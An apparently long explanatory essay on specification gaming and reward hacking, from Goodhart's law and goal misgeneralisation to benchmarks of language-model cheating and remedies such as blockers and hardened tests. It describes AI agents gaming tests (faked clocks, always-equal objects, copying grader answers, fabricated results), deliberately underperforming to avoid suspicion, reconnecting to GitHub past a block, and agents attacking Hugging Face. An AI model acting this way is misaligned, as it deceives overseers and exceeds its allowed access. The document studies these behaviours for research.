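Goodhart's law is less precise than the theorem but explains more about causes. Charles Goodhart first stated it in 1975, when he wrote about economic policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones.

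Regressional failures come from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. Among Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, mutants that were fast only some of the time could pass his single test by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid this effect while the measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. These claims are compatible because discounting a lucky score makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't make the candidate better.

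In extremal failures, the proxy works over the usual range and stops working outside it. Sims's swimmers left that range gradually, by twitching faster, while Robert Feldt's landing software crossed a sharp limit. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed its makers designed it for.

The Roomba fits the causal kind, in which an action breaks the link between the goal and the measure. Collisions normally cause bumper presses. By driving backwards, the robot prevented the presses but not the collisions.

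Adversarial failures need someone else with a different goal. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives a version with animals, in which trainers rewarded dolphins for finding rubbish and dead seagulls in their tank. The dolphins learned to make rubbish and hunt living seagulls.

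The Roomba could count as adversarial too, if we treat the robot as an agent whose goal is reward rather than as the designer's tool. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post about Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The catalogues support the second objection to some extent, because noise makes a result only a little worse than its score, and people don't submit stories about that.

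### When more optimisation makes things worse

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how likely the measure is to differ greatly from the goal.

An invented example shows why rare, large errors matter so much. A program generates a million candidates whose true quality averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Each candidate's score equals its quality, except that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 1,000 points to its score without changing its quality.

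| Candidates kept | Share that use the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 100 |
| Best-scoring 1% | 1% | about 126 |
| Best-scoring 0.01% | 100% | 100 |

Moderate selection works well, but strict selection eliminates the entire gain. If the bug also ruined the candidates that used it, strict selection would leave the designer worse off than choosing at random.

Selection can become stricter just because the agent becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with hand-written proxy rewards in several environments. Training on these rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The study also varied model size, how finely the agent could control its actions, observation noise and training time. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones.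 Finer control can matter because some gaps are small, like the ones between a Roomba's front and rear bumpers, which only a robot that steers precisely could exploit.

In some settings, the true reward fell sharply once the agent passed a certain level of ability, so tests of a weak agent may not predict how a stronger one will behave. Skalse and colleagues mention a related surprise with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal that many researchers had studied. In 2021, an agent discovered cartwheeling, which beat previous results by so much that it broke the simulator.

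The figure of 5 in 9 isn't an estimate of how often gaming happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the proxies to study misspecification. The agents were also small by today's standards. Rogero reports mixed results from studies of language models in 2025 and 2026. One found less gaming in more capable models, while two found more, each with one company's models as an exception.

### Is it gaming only in hindsight?

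The definition of specification gaming depends on what the designer intended. Designers often fail to foresee a loophole, but they can still know what they want before they see the result. So "gaming" isn't just a name for results the designer turned out not to like, as a sceptic might say.

Smingleigh wanted a robot that didn't bump into things. In the invented example, driving forwards is better for anyone who minds collisions at all, so exactly how bad a collision is hardly affects the verdict.

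A fair test is whether the designer would have accepted the behaviour if somebody had described it before training. Nobody asking for a sorting program would accept one that always returns an empty list, but DeepMind's researchers would presumably have accepted a strange move that helped AlphaGo win.

The test doesn't always give a clear answer. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Lapuschkin and colleagues on a network that played a pinball video game. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without using the flippers. A real machine would soon have ended the turn for tilting. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a rational choice from a pure scoring point of view. The result should please someone who only wanted a high score, but not someone who wanted to know whether the network could play pinball.

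Skalse and colleagues' definition still has this problem, because somebody has to supply the true reward. But that person has to state the reward, so others can see whether the verdict depends on a debatable choice.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers trained an agent on levels like these and then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

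*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. With the coin elsewhere, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could simply come from avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs through a level will often pick up a coin on the way, so the 59.13% is little evidence of partial success.

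In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for cases where a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though its training feedback was correct. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. They then replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot, skilfully avoiding obstacles but repeatedly losing points, even though it could observe its rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability and did less damage.

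This can also happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each containing two letters whose values it had to ask for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

The reward at the moment of failure usually distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming. The backwards Roomba earned a high reward while it did the wrong thing, so more training would only have made it better at driving backwards. The agent that followed the bad bot earned a very low reward, so its designers could have found the problem by checking its reward. Training in a wider range of situations can fix goal misgeneralisation without changing the reward, as Shah and colleagues found with CoinRun.

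Making the agent more capable might not help in either case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world can help a system that plans towards the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

The boundary depends on what "specification" includes. Shah and colleagues mean the scoring function, which was correct in CoinRun. Krakovna and colleagues also include the choice of training environment, so by their definition, training levels with the coin always in the same place are a faulty specification. Krakovna is an author of both works, so the difference looks more like a change of terms than a disagreement about what happened.

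Sometimes nobody knows enough about the training to tell whether the feedback was wrong or the model's goal misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had rewarded informative answers only to harmless questions, this was probably goal misgeneralisation. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can also occur in the same system.

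### Where do the classifiers belong?

The classifiers fall close to this boundary, so people sort them differently. Krakovna's list includes the one that timed the disk. Gwern Branwen separates biased data from wrong objectives, but puts the same classifier under wrong objectives. Rogero counts the pneumonia network as reward hacking, arguing that reward hacking requires only that one measure stand in for another. Shah and colleagues treat misleading correlations in images as a robustness problem, the wider category that includes goal misgeneralisation.

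The cases differ in whether the shortcut scored higher in training than the intended behaviour would have. In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier could get every training picture right by looking at either the animal or the background. The training data didn't favour the wrong rule over the right one, so this case is closer to CoinRun.

The pneumonia network is closer to the Roomba. When the two hospitals had very different pneumonia rates, a network that used only signs of disease would have scored worse on their images than one that also used the hospital. The labels and the loss were reasonable, but together with those images they favoured the shortcut. Rogero's classification therefore seems right for this case, at least if the data count as part of the specification.

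The disk-timing classifier is harder to categorise. In the worked example it scored 95%, and a perfect picture recogniser would have scored 100%, so the shortcut didn't score higher than the intended behaviour, but it was much easier to find. On the original disk it looks like gaming, because its score is high. With the pictures already in memory, its score drops to 50%, which looks more like a failure to generalise.

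A shortcut isn't always a fault. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites press reports about a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler is some evidence of malignancy. As long as they keep doing so, using it might make the classifier more accurate. But a doctor who wants an independent second opinion would get one based partly on their own decision to measure the growth.

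## Do systems that understand the intent still game the specification?

The Roomba had only sensor readings and a reward, so it couldn't infer what Smingleigh wanted. A language model can usually explain the purpose of a task, so it seems reasonable to hope that it will serve that purpose even when the tests or the reward don't fully capture it.

A model can understand an intention without acting on it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that gets a high score from the grader, the program or model that evaluates the answers. If a solution that passes the tests without solving the problem scores as well as one that solves it, training reinforces both, even if the model can explain the difference.

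### Asking a model not to cheat

METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, gave models research programming tasks with automatic scores and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one case, according to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the model replaced the function that reads the clock. If the score depends on how fast a program runs, a false clock raises the score without making the program faster.

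METR also tried telling the model what it wanted. Rogero reproduces the results for a task that, judging by the longest prompt, involved speeding up a script for training neural networks:

| What the prompt added | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

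Mentioning the designer's intention probably didn't make things worse. The figures would fit 20 attempts per prompt, and the difference between 80% and 95% would then be only three attempts, which could easily be chance. For the same reason, the table can't show whether the last two prompts helped a little. None of the prompts came close to solving the problem. The failure of the Alzheimer's prompt is the most informative, because that prompt explains why a script that only appears fast would be useless.

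*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test of five models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, often after being told not to. The results depended heavily on wording, and another language model judged them, so the exact rates don't mean much.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Someone still has to decide which attempts count as reward hacking, though Zhong and colleagues avoided most of that work by making the tests contradict the instructions.

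ImpossibleBench adapts programming tasks from SWE-bench, which contains faults from real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained puzzles. A language model altered the tests for these tasks. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected answer, so if a function should return 4, the test might require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that follows these instructions should therefore score 0%.

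GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%). For SWE-bench, the researchers had checked that the original correct repair failed the altered tests. The puzzles had no standard solutions to check, so a few of them may have been possible to pass without cheating.

The working environment may explain part of the gap between 76% and 2.9%. On SWE-bench, the models could run commands and edit many files, while on the puzzles they could only submit answers. Zhong and colleagues found that adding tools usually increased cheating, and suspect this is because the models had trained in similar environments.

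Some of the methods are hard to explain as honest mistakes because they would be useless in the finished software. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so a test could compare it with two different words and find a match both times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that made a function give a different answer the second time it received the same input.

The wording of the instructions mattered more here than in METR's table. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles with looser instructions and 1% with the strict ones. The loosest version asked the model to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it is hard to fault a model for choosing the tests. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions mentioned only the description. On SWE-bench, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only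 from 66% to 54%.

### The reasons models write down

A model given an impossible task can only cheat or give up. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead gave 13 models tasks that had shortcuts but could also be done honestly.

One task was to find certain records in a large log file, which took roughly eight steps. In one run, o3 looked through the folder, found a file with the answers that the grader used, and copied them in two steps. Another task was to train a classifier and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the trained classifier, and submitted an empty file along with made-up results.

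The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly from example answers instead of reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But Thaman found a difference in the same direction among the models of all four companies in the study.

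Some of the models write out their reasoning before they act, and in 72% of their exploit episodes that reasoning explicitly justified the exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's justification was that it was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Another model reasoned that looking in the extra folder would be more efficient than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs.

These explanations show that the models had noticed the shortcut and considered whether to take it, whereas GenProg's programs deleted the answer files without any such reasoning. But the explanations mostly describe the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so they don't show that the models recognised it as wrong. The models may have knowingly taken the shortcut in the remaining 28% too, since written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

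*BAITBENCH* (2026) has stronger evidence on this point. It tested seven agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, on artificial machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and a prompt that drew attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

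The 57.1% is about four times the highest rate in Thaman's standard tasks. A planted shortcut may be easier to find than one that happens to lie in a folder, so the difference doesn't show that models became four times worse. *BAITBENCH* presents its result as a lower bound on how often agents exploit available shortcuts, which seems too strong a claim to base on three kinds of shortcut in artificial data.

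### Following the grader or the user

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted as it did, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would behave differently if it had different beliefs about its grader.

A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to please the user usually behave the same way, because the grader mostly rewards what users want. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a case where the grader rewards something users don't want. Telling the model about the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice.

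Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through extra training on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did programming tasks in which they could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the task.

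The models were two checkpoints, meaning copies saved at different points in training, from OpenAI's work on o3. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that acted only on the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because those wishes always conflicted with the grader's criteria. The later checkpoint followed the grader, sometimes acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning.

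The study uses odds for its comparisons of coding style because percentages near 0% or 100% can understate such an effect. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the earlier checkpoint and about 68 for the later one.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They also compared an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with one that had learned to reward hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

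These results are the most direct evidence that a model can know what its developers want and do something else. However, the checkpoints had been trained for capabilities, without safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also affected more than beliefs about the grader. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set, probably because both made it pay more attention to honesty.

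### The goblins

Language models game rewards by accident, much as simpler systems do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1's release, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding playful and nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

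The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, perhaps partly because OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

The model produced more goblins because they earned a little extra reward, much as the soccer robot vibrated against the ball. This could happen even if the model knew nothing about the reward.

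Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to tell such a habit from knowing gaming. They would train a copy of the model on documents stating that the grader dislikes goblins. The goblins should mostly remain, at least at first, if they were only a habit, but disappear if the model was mentioning them to please the grader.

The difference also affects how easily people notice the problem. The goblins were easy to notice because anyone could count them. But Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct solution and then deliberately submitted a worse one, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

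### Three measurements of one model

If a model cheats on a test, it is hard to tell what the model can do. METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The answer depended on how METR treated the attempts with cheating, according to R&D World:

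| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, that ten of the tasks take a person about 20 hours each. The model solves two without cheating, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR excludes the five tasks where the model cheated, the rate is two out of five, or 40%. Only the 70% rate would put the model's time horizon above 20 hours.

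None of the treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success can overrate the model. Leaving these attempts out removed much of the data on long tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

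OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. That is a reason for caution, but METR still published a result that was awkward for OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, behaviour of this kind caused harm outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

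Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze, they concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. This conclusion is narrower than Rogero's description of agents apparently seeking to cheat on their tests, though an agent trying to get a high score would have good reason to learn how the scorer works.

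The evidence is limited because OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 7% of the transcripts they examined were also spoofed, so they couldn't assume that every record of what an agent did was accurate.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack rewards more. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found less reward hacking in stronger models.

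The studies probably conflict partly because they count different things. SpecBench asks agents to build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests of individual features, such as separate database commands. A hidden set of tests uses those features together. Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

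Suppose an agent passes all the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. It may have written code that only recognises the visible tests, as one agent did with a 2,900-line table that it passed off as a compiler. Or it may have tried to build a working database and failed to make the parts work together. Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests. A correct program would, but an honest attempt may still fail some hidden tests. Weaker models make more honest mistakes, so the gap overstates how much they game the tests.

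*ImpossibleBench* has the opposite bias, because it counts only cheating that succeeds. If a weak model tries to cheat but breaks the program, it scores as honest. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the altered versions of easier tasks. They suggest that a model may need to understand the software before it can cheat.

Thaman's benchmark suggests that capability isn't the main factor. The next table shows four of its models, with exploit rates for the standard tasks and for harder versions that had the same shortcuts:

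| Model | Standard tasks correct | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally good at the tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard ones. Differences in training are a more likely explanation than differences in ability.

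All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be significant on their own. Successful honest solutions typically took 23 steps on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. A more capable model might therefore cheat less on a given task because it can do the work, but cheat more in practice because people give it harder tasks.

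### Is "cheating" the right word?

*ImpossibleBench* gave language models a written instruction not to modify the tests, and some modified them anyway. Language models are therefore a much weaker case for Kian's argument on the programming forum that a program can't cheat because it breaks no rule.

The word fits other cases less well. Nobody had told o3 to stay out of the folder with the answers. According to Rogero, Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks, and the reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer who did the same at work would be saving the company time, but it is a problem here because the test was supposed to measure whether the model could solve the task itself.

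A model can also misunderstand what someone wants. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop software from using outdated settings, but the altered test required an outdated one. The model kept that setting and said this preserved compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, but they count it as cheating either way.

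The term "specification gaming" covers all these cases without implying anything about what the model understood. "Cheating" is reasonable when the model breaks a clear instruction, or when its reasoning shows that it recognised the result as invalid, whether or not it feels guilt or anything else. By this standard, the agents that knowingly submitted invalid results were cheating, but the Roomba wasn't. Whether o3 was cheating when it copied answers would depend on what it wrote before copying them.

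## Can the loopholes be closed?

Smingleigh could probably have closed the Roomba's loophole by fitting a rear bumper. Victoria Krakovna argues that this kind of answer is less convincing for a list of fifty loopholes.

A good remedy should therefore also work on loopholes that nobody has found yet. Some remedies do, but each deals with only one kind of mistake. Saving pictures in random order defeats every trick that depends on their position, and potential-based shaping stops a robot from earning extra points by going in circles. Researchers have also tried broader remedies.

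### Blocking the bad actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) left the rewards in three Atari games unchanged and stopped the agent from taking certain actions. For each game, they chose an outcome that should never happen. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, that outcome was losing a life on the first level.

For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something forbidden, the researcher substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and used it to supervise the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours.

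In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every forbidden outcome. Road Runner was harder, because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than it could on the second. The final Blocker reduced deaths from about one every 200 frames without supervision to about one every 10,000.

An earlier Blocker had seemed to work too. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to get itself killed by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because the position looked so different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the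 average death rate by a factor of 20.

With the penalty but no Blocker, the agent never completely stopped causing the forbidden outcomes. In Pong, the main reason seems to be that it kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden area. Once it had learned to stay out, it stopped getting penalties, and further training gradually undid what it had learned.

The biggest drawback is the human time needed to collect examples for the Blocker:

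time = seconds per observation × observations per forbidden action × forbidden actions needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of forbidden actions took about 4.4 hours of supervision, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one forbidden action every 166 observations. A safer agent would need far more supervision. If it had already learned to avoid the forbidden area and attempted a forbidden action only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would take about 111 days. More recent systems for coding agents use written rules and language models for supervision.

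### Asking people what looks right

Designers can also avoid writing a reward function by asking people to judge the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers or video clips. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. Developers have used this method widely for language models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

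The method replaces one proxy with another, because people can only reward what looks good to them. In work by Christiano and colleagues from 2017, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball but, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, learned only to appear to grasp it. In a flat video, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. A second camera might have exposed the difference, but somebody would have had to suspect the problem to add one.

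Language models that replace the human judges have a similar weakness. The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained coding models to build web pages. When the judge saw only the code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then had a program click buttons and fill in forms on each page, and a judge scored recordings of the results. Training with this judge produced better pages on new tasks without the growth in code length.

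### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judges would have had to make a huge number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings). This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

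The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers and a confused description of a tornado out of 100. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

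The gold model isn't a perfect judge either. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. But the pattern is much smoother when averaged over many questions, and Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits it well:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score, starting from 0 when there is no selection. The distance d measures how much the selected answers differ from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling,

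d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The number α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β).

As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
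|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. The chosen answer's proxy score never falls as the number of answers grows, because adding answers can't lower the highest score. A developer who watches only the proxy score would therefore see steady improvement.

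Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that associates length with quality may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra words stop improving them.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally improved the gold scores.

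The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable agents often exploited hand-written rewards more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy.

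Their experiment also leaves out the problem seen with the robot hand, where the judge was fooled, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

Later work suggests that the curve isn't specific to the models of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a new formula that includes how much comparison data the proxy had. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

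A developer can stop training before the peak, though finding the peak requires a measure other than the proxy. They can also collect new judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four stages, the gain would be about 1.4. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages.

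### Hardening the tests

A coding agent's reward often comes from tests, which developers can make harder to cheat. Thaman compared the ordinary version of his benchmark with a hardened one. The hardened version gave agents access to fewer files, protected the files that affected grading, checked each step of the work, rejected badly formatted answers and randomised some intermediate results.

The average exploit rate across his 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. When the folder of answers that o3 had copied was no longer available, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had evidently been able to do the work before.

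Thaman based the ordinary version on common practice and didn't plant weaknesses in it, so other benchmarks could probably benefit from the same changes. But his software uses fixed rules to detect exploits and might miss a new kind, so the remaining 0.8% is a lower bound. He also expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

Developers can automate part of the search for weaknesses. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which one model looks for ways to cheat a test and another repairs the test. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, these repairs cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. The researchers had kept those exploits out of the loop, so the repairs also blocked exploits they weren't designed to stop.

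On Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. Cheats there may depend more on the details of each task, which would make repairs harder to reuse. A version of the loop that let the attacking model read the test's code did better. Repairs made with the help of Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, reduced the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating from 39% to 17%.

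### Agents that looked up the repair

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real software projects on GitHub. The agent gets a version of the software from before someone fixed a bug, and has to fix that bug. The original fix may still be in the project's stored history, where the agent can find it.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that looked up these later changes more and more during training. Its developers switched to a corrected version of the tasks and say they then repeatedly confirmed that their own model didn't cheat.

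In the case described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team deleted the links and labels that led to later versions of the project, but as training went on, the agents learned to reconnect it to GitHub or download a new copy. The team didn't want to cut off the internet entirely, because agents need it to read documentation and install other software.

A blocker stopped any command that contained both a link to a software project and a word associated with downloading, such as "git" or "curl". The agent also received a message explaining what it had done wrong. With the blocker, the average number of turns the agent took on a task rose from 50 to 130 during training, and the agent's performance improved.

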